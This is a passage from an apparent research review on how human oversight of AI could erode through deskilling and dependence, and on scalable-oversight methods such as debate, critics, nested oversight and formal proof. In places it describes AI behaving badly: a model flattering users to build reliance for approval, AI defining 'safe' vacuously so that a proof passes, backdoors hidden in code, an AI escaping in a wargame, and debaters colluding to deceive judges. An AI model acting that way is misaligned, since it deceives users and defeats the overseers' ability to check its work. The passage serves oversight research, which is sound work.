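However, with the skill equation alone, the fall in skill slows and then stops at a lower level, because nothing in the equation makes people practise even less once they are less skilled.

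### Lost apprenticeship and experts who train their replacements

The change affects newcomers much sooner than experienced staff. Under the old arrangement, someone who began with no skill would reach 6.3 after ten years. Someone who begins after AI has taken over the practice reaches only 3.2, and has half their predecessors' skill at every stage of their career. An experienced colleague who started at 10 still has 6.8 after the same ten years.

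Catalini and colleagues describe a "Missing Junior Loop", in which companies save money by giving AI the routine work that used to train beginners, and later find that they have fewer experts to check AI. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) makes a similar argument and adds that the damage may stay hidden while senior staff still screen the final results. The cost of each check would rise only later, as the pool of qualified people shrank. Young people's employment has fallen in occupations exposed to AI, which is consistent with companies giving beginners' work to AI, though how much of the fall AI caused is disputed.

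The other process is the "Codifier's Curse", in which experts help train their replacements. Suppose a lawyer corrects an AI system's draft contract. The company records the correction, and a developer uses it to train the next version, which then needs less help. Checking AI's work therefore helps AI take over more work later, including work that would have given people practice. One lawyer who refuses to take part changes little, because others can sell the same knowledge.

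This process needs people to keep teaching AI, so it doesn't depend on AI improving itself. It may also help oversight somewhat, since a system that has learned from a correction may make fewer errors that need checking. Catalini and colleagues leave this process out of their simplified core model to keep the mathematics manageable, so the model's results don't show how strong it would be.

### How lost skill could increase dependence

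For a feedback loop to exist, losing skill must make people use AI more. Lambiotte (2026) models this in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*. Each person in the model works either with or without AI, and tends to copy others who are doing better. Work without AI is worth as much as the person's skill, which runs from 0 to 1, while work with AI is worth the same amount for everyone. People gain skill when they work without AI and lose skill when they rely on it.

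A population of full experts takes up AI only if the value of AI is above 1, meaning that it beats an expert. Going back is much harder once everyone has lost their skills. Someone who gives up AI starts with almost no skill, does badly at first, and will often return to AI before anyone wants to copy them. In Lambiotte's main example, the population goes back only if the value of AI falls below 0.32. At a value of 0.6, people may keep using AI even though they would all produce more if they had kept their skills.

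A temporary advantage for AI can leave people relying on it after the advantage ends. In one set of simulations with 10,000 people, the value of AI rose temporarily from 0.6 to 1.2 and then returned to 0.6. If the rise lasted more than about 16 rounds of decisions, the population usually kept relying on AI afterwards. If people reconsidered their use of AI weekly, 16 rounds would take 16 weeks, but the model would then also assume that skills adapt over about five weeks. If skills took ten years to adapt and people reconsidered every two years, 16 rounds would take about 32 years.

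Whether a fully dependent population can go back depends on how fast people can relearn skills, not on how fast they lose them. When Lambiotte doubled the speed of relearning, the value below which people went back rose from 0.32 to 0.49. Faster loss of skill does make it easier for a population to become dependent in the first place.

The model is about doing work rather than checking it. It also assumes that skilled people get no more out of AI than unskilled people do, which is quite doubtful, since skilled people may, for example, be better at noticing its mistakes. If so, people who lost their skills would do worse with AI as well as without it, and would have less reason to turn to it than in the model.

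Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, show how an organisation could let its reviewers' skills fade even if it planned ahead and paid for all the harm its errors caused. Their simulated organisation uses an automated checker alongside human reviewers. A better checker reduces the benefit of extra human skill while the checker is working, so the organisation pays for less practice.

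| Automated checker | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Most informative | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The weakness is severe but mostly temporary, because the organisation starts retraining people as soon as it notices that the checker has failed. But if an opaque checker kept running and started to miss errors, the organisation would have no reason to begin retraining. Lost skill, dependence and opacity could do the most damage together in this case, because the organisation would be relying on a faulty checker and its staff would be too unpractised to catch what it missed.

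### Which effects come first?

In the skill illustration, the reviewer's skill falls by only 5 per cent in the first year, and half of the eventual loss takes about seven years. AI is changing much faster. By METR's measure, the length of the tasks that AI agents can finish has been growing about tenfold a year.

If AI kept improving at anything like this pace, oversight would fail mainly because AI had outpaced reviewers, long before they had lost much of their own skill. The slow loss of skill matters more if AI progress stalls.

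The seven-year figure comes from an invented value of d. If skill faded at a rate of 0.5 a year, half of the loss would happen in about 17 months, which is still slow compared with recent progress in AI.

Other effects are faster than the loss of skill. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers caught fewer dangerous commands within a single session. Developers release new models every few months, so any harm from training on poor feedback could recur several times in the roughly two years it takes skill to fall by a tenth.

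Skill that is lost slowly also returns slowly. Suppose the organisation in the illustration notices the problem after ten years, when skill is 6.8, and gives people all their practice back. After another ten years, skill would be only 8.8. AI can take over a job in a month, but people may need much longer to become good at it again.

### Advice that people follow more and more

An AI system's behaviour can also increase reliance on it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models a system that can only give advice. In each round, the person either follows the advice or does what they would have done anyway. The person comes to follow the advice more often when the system sends messages that build reliance, such as flattery, and may gradually follow it less often when those messages stop.

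The system in the model aims to maximize user approval. A helpful answer gets the most approval immediately. A message that builds reliance gets slightly less, but people who already rely on the system question its answers less and rate them more highly, so the message may increase approval later.

In Oberman's numerical example, such a message loses 0.1 units of approval and raises reliance from 0 to 1 per cent. The extra reliance adds 0.01 units in every later round, though each round counts for 5 per cent less than the one before. These gains total 0.097 over 14 later rounds, which is less than the 0.1 lost, and 0.102 over 15. The best strategy therefore includes building reliance in a conversation of 16 rounds, but not in one of 15.

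With the same numbers, but in a conversation that never ended and with reliance that didn't fade, the system would send 64 of these messages. By then the person would be following its advice in about 47 per cent of rounds. An evaluator who tested the system only in short conversations wouldn't see any of this.

This can happen without the system becoming more capable, as long as it keeps interacting with the same person. But Oberman works out the best possible strategy for gaining approval, and ordinary training might never find it. Oberman also assumes that approval rises with reliance. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave more thumbs-up ratings to conversations that could disempower them, which is consistent with this assumption but doesn't show that people's ratings rise as they become more reliant.

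Oberman finds that wiping the system's memory often enough removes the incentive to build reliance, and that an outside limit on its influence protects some of the person's control. Neither measure reverses decisions the person has already made on the system's advice or prevents deskilling, which Oberman's model leaves out. Someone who has followed a navigation app for years might be free to ignore it but unable to find the way without it.

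### Training AI on poor human judgement

Lost skill could also make AI worse. Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict their preferences. The main model is then trained to give answers that the second model scores highly. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out that this method relies on raters recognising good performance. Yet according to *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a review of major papers on the method found that most didn't report how well their raters agreed.

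Training on worse judgements could complete the loop that Mitchell and colleagues worry about, in which each system weakens the judgement used to train the next. Catalini and colleagues assume a related effect in their model, where AI drifts away from what people want whenever the measurability gap is positive. Neither group measures such a loop.

Careless raters wouldn't necessarily start such a loop, because random mistakes tend to cancel out. Suppose 11 people compare a correct answer with a wrong one, and each independently has a 70 per cent chance of choosing correctly. The majority will be right about 92 per cent of the time. But if the wrong answer is so fluent that each person has only a 40 per cent chance of choosing correctly, the majority will be right only about 25 per cent of the time, and adding more raters will make the result worse. The loop therefore requires raters to share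 a preference for some kind of bad answer, as they might if none of them still had the skill to recognise its flaws.

Developers can avoid the problem by rewarding results that a computer can check, such as working code or a valid proof, or by hiring specialists who still practise their profession without AI. They can also have an AI system judge the answers according to principles that people have written, but this works only if AI can be trusted to check AI.

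### What would break the loops?

The skill equation assumes that people learn nothing from checking AI's work. If they do learn from it, much of the predicted loss of skill disappears. For example, if an hour of checking taught half as much as an hour of doing the work, and people spent all the time AI freed on checking, long-run skill would be about 7.9 instead of 5. No study has yet established how much people learn from checking AI, so the assumption that they learn nothing may be the model's most important untested one.

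Simulated practice would help in the same way. If people spent all their freed time on simulation, skill would recover to about 7.9 at σ = 0.5 and to the full 10 at σ = 1. Catalini and colleagues argue that simulation can't take people beyond what is already known, because AI could also do any task that people could simulate perfectly. But an exercise can be useful without reproducing a whole job, and practice at finding planted faults might be enough to train a reviewer.

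The size of the loss also depends on how the model combines study with practice. If study matters more (γ = 0.8), the same cut in practice reduces long-run skill by 24 per cent instead of 50 per cent. If study matters less (γ = 0.2), skill falls by 67 per cent. Catalini and colleagues also use a simpler version of the equation, in which skill is proportional to practice. In that version, skill would fall by 75 per cent and the cost of a check would quadruple.

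Lower wages could offset or even reverse the effect of lost skill on cost. If reviewers with half the skill earned half as much, each check would cost the same as before. Catalini and colleagues also consider a case where pay rises faster than skill, which would make less skilled reviewers cheaper per check. But the formula measures only what a check costs, and someone who doesn't understand how payments work may miss a double charge however long they look.

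Other models have similar weak points. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) also finds that more AI help lowers long-run skill, but it assumes that this help is a perfect substitute for a person's own effort, which doesn't fit the students who spent more time reading when they had AI. In *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) build a model in which AI can either weaken or strengthen human thinking, and they describe irreversible decline as "a modeling hypothesis and an open empirical question".

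Companies may also preserve workers' skills for their own benefit. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a company that must decide how much to involve workers who are less productive than its AI. Involving them reduces output now but keeps them able to take over if the AI fails. If workers can change jobs and employers all pay about the same, a company may also offer more practice to attract people who want to build their skills.

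These motives have limits. Singh and colleagues find that if workers care little about learning, a company invests less in their skills when they are free to leave, because another employer may get the benefit. More reliable AI also makes a human fallback less necessary.

Regulators can require practice where companies wouldn't pay for it. Gan and Gan describe the US rules for nuclear reactor operators, who must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every three months to keep their active status. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning, and every operator takes a yearly operating test. In Gan and Gan's simulation, the organisation with the best checker has about 15 per cent higher costs if it is required to keep enough skill to catch half of all errors without the checker.

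The organisation would have to build up that skill before the checker failed. If reviewers lose 10 per cent of their skill each period and new training takes four periods to have any effect, they must start with 37 per cent more skill than the minimum to stay above it until the training takes effect. The organisation could also flag more work as suspicious during a failure. If reviewers wrongly flagged 20 per cent of sound work instead of 5 per cent, the share of errors they caught when the best checker first failed would rise from 21.5 to 50.6 per cent, but this would also cause many more delays.

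Who keeps practising may matter as well as how much they practise. Lambiotte simulated populations that all began with 70 per cent of people using AI and the same average skill. Some populations returned to working without AI and others became fully dependent on it, depending on how much of the skill non-users held. Non-users' skill had about three times as much influence on the outcome as the same amount of skill among AI users. An organisation that wants to be able to stop using AI might therefore do better to keep a small team that works without it than to give everyone an occasional day of practice, although nobody has tested this in a real workplace.

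## Can AI check AI where people no longer can?

The most promising technical reply to the worry about declining oversight is that the advances that make AI's work harder to judge also produce better tools for judging it, so people's oversight capacity could grow along with AI's abilities. In the formula that Catalini and colleagues use, halving a reviewer's skill doubles the cost of each check. But if an AI assistant also cut the time per check by three-quarters, the check would cost half what it did originally.

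### Why checking can be easier than producing

Payment code has to work in every situation, so one failure is enough to reject it. Suppose an AI critic tells the engineer at the online shop to delay the bank's reply by 40 seconds and count the charges. The critic may have tried thousands of situations to find this fault, and the engineer might never have found it alone. But the engineer can run the test in a minute and see the customer pay twice, without having to trust the critic.

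The advantage is smaller when the critic finds nothing. No single test can show that a customer will never pay twice, so the engineer would have to judge how thoroughly the critic had looked.

AI models are also better at checking solutions than producing them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested several models on hard programming problems and logic puzzles. The models solved 60 to 74 per cent of the problems, but correctly judged 76 to 91 per cent of solutions. A model that approved all its own solutions would be right only about as often as it solved the problems, so these models must have recognised some of their own mistakes.

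### Critics, debate and recursive assistance

In the simplest form of scalable oversight, one AI system does the work and another, the critic, looks for faults. A person then has to check whether the faults are real, because critics sometimes invent them.

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. Its supporters hope that lies are harder to defend than to expose. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two debaters arguing over whether the supersonic aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight. A judge who has never heard of Concorde might find the test flight more plausible. But the honest debater, who argues that it was a commercial flight, could point out that 100 passengers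 were on board, which the judge could look up. The other debater would then have to explain why a test flight had passengers, and the honest debater could challenge that explanation too.

Recursive assistance breaks a hard question into easier ones. The engineer may be unable to judge whether a whole payment system is safe, but can work out what happens if the bank replies after a retry. AI helps answer many such questions and combines the answers. In a related method, recursive reward modelling, people train AI evaluators that help them evaluate harder work. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes this as a hierarchy of evaluators that ultimately rests on human judgement. Breaking up a question can miss a fault that lies in how the parts interact, or one that goes unnoticed because the AI that chose the smaller questions left out the one that would have revealed it.

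### Does debate help the judge?

Carro and colleagues tested debate on 10 scientific and technological topics that most people know little about. They ran five experiments with 507 people in total, using two copies of the same Claude model as debaters. People chose the correct one of two statements 41.3 per cent of the time before reading a debate and 57.6 per cent of the time afterwards. When a single AI system argued for one answer and people could question it, their accuracy didn't improve.

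Debate helped, but people still got more than 40 per cent of the questions wrong, compared with half if they had guessed. Groups that used weighted votes got 65.3 per cent right. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that increase was small enough to be chance.

Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85 to 79 per cent, though the drop could be due to chance. These judges started out far more accurate than the people did, so debate had fewer errors to correct. Adding more AI judges didn't significantly help. In panels of similar models, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than judges in an incorrect minority switched to the right one.

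Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps weaker AI judges. In their version, one copy of a model proposed a solution, another copy agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model decided whether it was correct. Debate helped in three of the five pairs of models they tested, compared with letting the proposer argue unopposed. It raised a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers by 7 to 16 points, mostly because judges approved fewer wrong solutions.

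The judge didn't need to be good at the task. In one of the successful pairs, the judge could solve only 12.5 per cent of the puzzles alone, while the debater could solve 62.5 per cent. Success seemed to depend on the critic being better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and on the judge testing what the critic said. This is encouraging for people overseeing work they couldn't do themselves, but five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

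In the two pairs where debate failed, the critic was no better at checking than the judge, and the judge checked less once it had a critic. In one of these pairs, judges worked through the problem themselves in 67 to 82 per cent of their correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 per cent with one. AI reviewers can apparently become careless in much the same way as people.

A single critique gave almost all of the benefit, so the method can skip further rounds of argument and use less computing power. But these tasks had definite answers that a computer could confirm, and Elasky and colleagues don't claim that the method would work for judging a research plan or a government policy.

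### What happens as the gap in ability grows?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often a weaker AI system can successfully oversee a stronger one. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to catch or stop an opponent, and rated the players with Elo scores, the system used in chess. The overseer's chance of winning depends on the difference between its score in the game, G, and the opponent's, H:

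chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Equal scores give a 50 per cent chance of winning, and a 400-point disadvantage gives about 9 per cent. But a 400-point gap in general ability may give the stronger system a larger or smaller advantage in a particular game, because the overseer's role may be easier or harder than the opponent's. Engels and colleagues therefore measured how skill in each role changed with general ability.

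They then calculated the success of nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees one stronger still. Smaller gaps make each step easier, but every step has to succeed. If each of ten steps works 95 per cent of the time, all ten will work only about 60 per cent of the time. The table gives their estimates for a total gap of 400 points, using the best number of steps for each game.

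| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the player who is secretly working against the others | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which debater is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot harmful behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate had the highest success rate, but it gives almost no help at this gap, because a judge who tossed a coin would win half the time. Success generally fell further as the gap grew. The games also differed in which side gained more from greater ability. In debates, better judges did better, but stronger debaters were no harder to judge. In Backdoor Code, attackers gained more than overseers, mainly because stronger attackers wrote more backdoors that worked rather than hiding them better.

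These percentages don't predict how well real oversight will work. The games were simple, the researchers told the models to misbehave, and the models were much weaker than today's. The estimates also assume that the measured trends continue. The finding that the size of the gap matters is more useful, because it means gradual progress is easier to oversee than a sudden jump. If each new model is only a little better than the last, developers can use a model they already understand to help check the new one.

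But gradual progress also means more rounds of oversight. Engels and colleagues point out that if each round has a probability p of permanent failure, the chance of keeping control through n rounds is (1 − p)^n. With a new model every six months and a 5 per cent risk each time, that chance would fall to about 36 per cent after ten years. The calculation applies only to failures that people can't reverse, and these may be a small share of all failures.

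### Help that makes people miss more errors

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study of people using AI help to judge AI-related tasks, found a serious problem. The researchers collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people recruited through the research platform Prolific. The 3,957 items came from eight datasets and covered tasks such as checking facts, recognising deception by AI, and deciding whether an agent's plan was safe. Three people judged each item without help, three with one kind of AI help, and three with another. The researchers took the most common answer from each group.

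Anthropic's Sonnet model gave one kind of help by offering three possible answers in random order, with a reason for each. Google's Gemini model gave the other by splitting the task into smaller questions, suggesting answers where it was confident, and leaving the person to answer the rest.

| Kind of help | All items | Items the model got wrong | Items the model got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three possible answers (Sonnet) | 62.5% unaided, 61.7% with help | 36.7% unaided, 20.6% with help | 7.3 points higher with help |
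| Smaller questions (Gemini) | 62.5% unaided, 64.5% with help | 36.2% unaided, 21.8% with help | 11.5 points higher with help |

Sonnet's help barely changed people's overall accuracy, but they corrected far fewer of its mistakes. Sonnet alone was right on 65.3 per cent of items, so it got about 347 wrong in every 1,000. People got 127 of those right without help, but only 71 with it. They also got about 48 more of the other items right with help, which almost cancelled out the loss. A company that measured only total accuracy would conclude that the help made little difference, even though it removed nearly half of the corrections that human oversight was meant to provide.

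People also became worse at recognising detailed plans that were unsafe. They identified 89.7 per cent without help, 81.2 per cent with Sonnet's help and 84.9 per cent with Gemini's. Showing alternative answers did little to prevent this. On a test of recognising deception, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another on its list was right, only 11 per cent of those who picked from the list chose the right one.

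Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational, so they don't establish that the help caused the difference. They also tested each kind of help with only one model, so the results can't show whether the method or the model mattered more. They chose tasks on which models often fail, which makes missed corrections easy to measure but more common than with a reliable system.

The human judgements were still valuable. Always choosing correctly between the unaided human answer and Sonnet's would have raised accuracy to 78.0 per cent. The researchers tried to automate this choice using 260 combinations of data, confidence measures, and human and AI answers. Even with the best rule for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the better single source.

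### Why the same kind of help worked for court cases

AI help had much better results in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, by Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026). A default judgment is a ruling for the party that sued because the other side never responded. The Los Angeles court receives up to 30,000 requests a year for them in debt cases, and its lawyers have about four minutes to check each request. The researchers audited 188 debt cases in which the court had granted a default judgment and found that 4 per cent had defects that should have prevented it.

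They trained 66 law students to review these cases and randomly assigned some of them an AI tool. For each legal requirement, such as a last payment within the past four years, the tool gave a recommendation and showed the passage in the court files that supported it. Software first confirmed that the passage appeared in the files. Students with the tool were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took 25.9 per cent less time.

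The studies' results differ partly because the court tool was right much more often. It was 87 to 98 per cent accurate, depending on the requirement, and outperformed unaided students on every one. A student who accepted every recommendation without reading it would also have beaten the unaided students, so higher overall accuracy doesn't show that people became better at catching the tool's errors.

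Worledge and colleagues found a weaker version of the same problem. Students caught most of the tool's mistakes, but students working without it tended to do slightly better on the questions it got wrong. The study included few serious defects. In the 11 reviews where a defect should have led to rejection, students caught eight without the tool and nine with it. They improved more at noticing that a creditor had asked for too much money, catching 11 of 18 instances without the tool and 17 with it.

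The tasks also differed. A student can check a date against a highlighted sentence in seconds, but no single sentence settles whether an AI system is being deceptive. The students also had legal training, 80 minutes of preparation and a checklist. Together the studies suggest that help is safest when it points people to evidence they can check themselves. Shi and colleagues cite another experiment by Jain and colleagues in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw its evidence without its verdict.

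### Proofs that nobody has read

Machine-checked proof can provide much stronger evidence. A person or an AI writes the proof in a formal language, and a program checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Trusting the result mostly requires trusting a small core of that program, which experts can examine once and then use for every proof. Even if an AI system wrote millions of lines that nobody understands and was trying to deceive people, the checker would still reject an invalid step.

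For example, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Claude wrote 13 million lines and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems in 11 days. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year project on the same theorem, ran the checks independently and reports in *FLT* (2026), on the blog Xena, that the proof is correct.

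People didn't need to read the proof because they could read the one-line statement it proved. But the checker doesn't help them understand the proof. Buzzard still plans to produce a document that lets people explore the modern proof, and doubts that Anthropic will produce one.

AI is making this method practical for ordinary software as well. Experts once needed 20 person-years to verify the core of a single operating system. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). At 1,000 lines an hour, one person would need about a century of full-time work to read them.

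These proofs cover less than readers might assume from the phrase "verified software". For example, some show that certain test programs built from a library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. This rules out an important kind of security flaw, but a program without memory errors can still have other bugs, such as charging a customer twice.

Someone must also choose the right property to prove. Suppose the shop asks for a proof that the software never charges a payment request more than once. If a retry creates a new request for the same order, the customer can pay twice and the proof will still be valid. The engineer should have asked for a proof that the software never charges for an order more than once. A reviewer who understood payments could spot this mistake from one sentence of the specification, but without that knowledge they could study the whole proof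 and miss it.

*Verified but Vacuous* (2026) distinguishes three requirements: the checker must accept the proof, the proof must be about the specification, and the specification must express what people want. An AI system could define "safe payment" as a condition that is always true and then prove that every payment is safe. Software can confirm that the proof refers to the definition, but people still have to judge whether the definition makes sense. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a company that verifies software, argue that this judgment has become the main bottleneck as proofs become easier to produce. Their company would benefit if customers agreed, but the payment example shows why they are probably right.

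Many questions about AI, such as whether a benefits decision was fair, have no formal specification. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes getting some of the same protection from a conversation. A person accepts an AI's answer only if it passes a series of checks, each with a known limit on how often a false claim can pass. If that limit were one in four, a false claim would pass ten checks at most about once in a million attempts. The limit has to hold even when the AI's earlier answers influence which question comes next, and for many real questions nobody knows how to design such a check.

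### Do AI checkers make the same mistakes?

Different AI models can share faults, and Shi and colleagues measured how much the errors of two models, Sonnet and Gemini, overlap. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means two sources are always right and wrong together, the two models scored 0.60, while people and a model scored 0.41.

Suppose two checkers each miss one fault in five. If their errors were independent, both would miss 4 per cent of faults. With a correlation of 0.60, as between two AI systems, both would miss 13.6 per cent. With a correlation of 0.41, as between a person and an AI system, both would miss 10.6 per cent. A person and an AI system together therefore miss fewer faults than two AI systems with the same error rates, but their errors are still far from independent because some items are hard for everyone.

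The figures cover only two models and one set of tasks, but they suggest that having a person check is worthwhile even if the person is no more accurate than another AI system. That benefit shrinks if people see the AI's answer first and repeat its mistakes. It would shrink further if they learned their profession from the same AI.

Debate doesn't remove this problem, since both debaters are often copies of one model. If that model lacks the information that a bank sometimes replies late, neither debater will mention it. More capable systems might also cooperate to deceive the judge, a risk that Engels and colleagues deliberately left out of their experiment.

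An organisation can test an AI checker by planting faults for it to find, as Anthropic did with its automated check. But people can plant only the kinds of fault they know about, and a capable model might recognise the planted ones as tests. Another AI system might be able to invent better faults, but someone would then have to decide whether that system was good enough at this.

The small program that checks formal proofs largely avoids this regress, because experts can inspect it directly and it doesn't change each time AI improves. But no comparable program can check whether a critic has overlooked an important argument.

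### When AI checking preserves human oversight

People can oversee AI without understanding every line of its work. The engineer can still oversee payments without reading any code if the engineer decides what the software must never do, a checker that people have shown to be reliable confirms that the software never does it, and the engineer can block the release if the check fails.

Some evidence suggests that a few well-placed human decisions can be enough to oversee AI work. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) had AI agents carry out social science studies from start to finish. When the agents worked without constraints, 72 of 100 runs had a critical failure. In another 100 runs, ordinary code handled the data and statistics, and people approved the research question, the method and the final publication decision. Of these runs, 16 had a critical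 failure. A smaller follow-up suggested that the code and the human decisions each contributed to the improvement.

The people in that experiment could still judge whether a study's method was credible. They approved the work at three stages, yet 35 per cent of the runs failed the expert reviewers' test for a credible method. A manager who approved the same three stages without understanding them would add much less.

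AI checking can also leave people with too little oversight even when it lets them review more work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) concludes that automating AI research could narrow or widen the gap between the oversight needed and the oversight people achieve. If a checker lets the engineer review four times as many changes and the shop responds by producing ten times as many, a smaller share will get a proper review.

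AI replaces human oversight when it checks the work, sets the standard and confirms that the checker is reliable. Suppose the shop's agent writes the code, a second system decides what to test, and a third reports to the engineer that everything passed. Payments might be safer than when people checked them, and the shop might reasonably prefer this. But if all three systems used a wrong definition of a double charge, the engineer would get the same report as if the code were correct. The engineer could still press the stop button, but would have no independent reason to until customers complained.

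## Would people notice the decline and reverse it in time?

If oversight declined gradually, over twenty years for example, people would have many chances to respond. Companies, voters and governments eventually responded to unsafe cars and polluted rivers. To reverse a decline in oversight, people would have to notice it, decide to act, and still be able to repair the oversight.

### AI as normal technology

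The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for calm in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that AI methods can improve quickly while their effects on society arrive slowly, because organisations have to build products around the methods and then change how people work. Factories took decades to benefit much from electric motors because owners first had to rearrange their production lines. In slides with the same title, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades". On catastrophic risks, he says there is work to do but "we're on track".

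Narayanan and Kapoor also expect human jobs to shift towards controlling AI, much as industrial workers went from lifting things to running the machines that lift them. This control includes deciding what an AI system should do, limiting what it can access, and building in ways to stop it. They think companies will want this control anyway, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business.

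If they are right about jobs, people would get plenty of practice at oversight, which could prevent much of the skill loss that Catalini and colleagues predict. But companies can automate control too, as Anthropic has done with most of Claude Code's permission requests. The business argument also covers only mistakes that a company discovers and has to pay for, whereas subpostmasters paid for Horizon's mistakes.

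Narayanan clarified the limits of the argument in a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, where he called the framework correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity". The framework therefore applies to the case considered here, in which AI improves without an intelligence explosion. It is hard to test because several surprising years may not disprove a claim about decades. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this even when recent events seem to favor them. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they find it strange that disappointment with a single product, OpenAI's GPT-5, won people over to their view.

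*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on an online forum, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually but denies that this makes AI a continuation of earlier technologies. For oversight, the most important difference is probably that AI can do the work of the people who would notice a problem. Electric motors changed factories enormously, but human inspectors still checked whether the factories were safe.

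Adoption has also been uneven. AI agents spread quickly in software development while remaining rare in most other work, so nurses and tax inspectors may be able to learn from what happens to programmers. Hospitals that don't yet use AI can also serve as a comparison and still train doctors without it. But programmers themselves have had little extra time to notice a decline and reverse it.

### Would people resist?

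The philosopher Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that accounts of gradual decline leave out most of what societies do when a technology threatens them. Jedlička mainly criticizes Kasirzadeh's scenario and that of Kulveit and colleagues. Both contain many feedback loops, but in Jedlička's reading every loop makes the risk worse. For instance, job losses might weaken a government, which might then regulate AI badly and allow more job losses. Such a loop leaves out the possibility that voters will replace the government.

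Jedlička describes several processes that could change the course of events:

- **Interpretation.** People act on what they believe is happening. A rumour can bankrupt a healthy bank if enough customers believe it and withdraw their money, and fear of AI could similarly change policy before the feared harm arrives.
- **Mobilisation.** People who share an interpretation can organise. Jedlička's examples run from the Luddites, who attacked power looms in 1811 and 1812, to the strike in which American screenwriters demanded rules on AI in 2023. Workers threatened by AI are often skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise than weavers did.
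- **Conflict.** People whose income depends on AI can organise too, and may defend it against those who lost their jobs or their independence.
- **Differences between countries.** The European Union, China and the United States have different institutions, so a worldwide decline at one pace is unlikely.

Jedlička uses "social singularity" for the point when the expectation of transformative AI becomes strong enough to redirect AI's development. This could happen before such AI exists, and might even keep it from being built.

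The criticism is largely fair. Kulveit and colleagues propose remedies but do not model whether people would adopt them. However, Jedlička is careful to distinguish resistance from successful correction. A failed revolt can strengthen the existing order, and the Luddites' direct effect was short-lived. Jedlička also warns of survivorship bias. Societies have often escaped technological traps, but that does not guarantee they will escape one involving AI that thinks better than people do.

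People also tend to organise around losses they can feel, such as lost jobs or pay, rather than a fall from 60 to 40 per cent in the share of errors that reviewers catch. Protests about jobs could still protect oversight by accident, since a union agreement that reserves some work for people also helps them keep their skills. But if AI companies responded with generous payments to displaced workers, the anger might fade while people continued to lose their skills.

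### Noticing the decline

A decline in oversight can look like efficiency. Suppose a benefits agency starts using AI to decide claims. The average decision takes 3 days instead of 30, each claim costs half as much to process, and caseworkers overrule 1 per cent of decisions, down from 6 per cent. The agency would see the same figures whether the AI was excellent or the caseworkers had stopped reading the files.

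To tell the difference, the agency has to measure the people as well as the system. The research on oversight suggests four measures:

| Measure | How to collect it | Who collects it now |
|---|---|---|
| Performance without AI | Give staff new but equally hard cases each year, with the AI switched off | Researchers, mostly in short studies. US nuclear reactor operators take a yearly operating test |
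| Share of planted errors caught | Add known faults to ordinary work | Airport security, which inserts images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. Anthropic did it in an experiment |
| Justified overrides | Have independent experts recheck a random sample, including decisions that staff left alone | Mostly researchers |
| Time to restore manual work | Switch the system off for a day and record what fails | Few organisations. The accounting firm found out by removing its software |

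Lin and colleagues recommend the first two for people who oversee AI. They suggest planting bugs for software engineers to diagnose and giving doctors patient charts with deliberate errors. They want these checks to be periodic and fairly light, because constant monitoring would be a burden and an organisation mainly needs an early warning.

The third measure needs some care, because the overall override rate can stay the same while caseworkers catch fewer of the AI's errors. Suppose experts recheck 1,000 of the agency's decisions and find that the AI got 40 wrong. Caseworkers had overruled 30 decisions, 20 of them correctly, so they fixed half of the errors and two-thirds of their overrides were justified. A year later the AI again gets 40 wrong and caseworkers again overrule 30, but only 8 of those overrides are correct. The override rate is 3 per cent in both years, but the share of errors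 fixed has fallen from 50 to 20 per cent.

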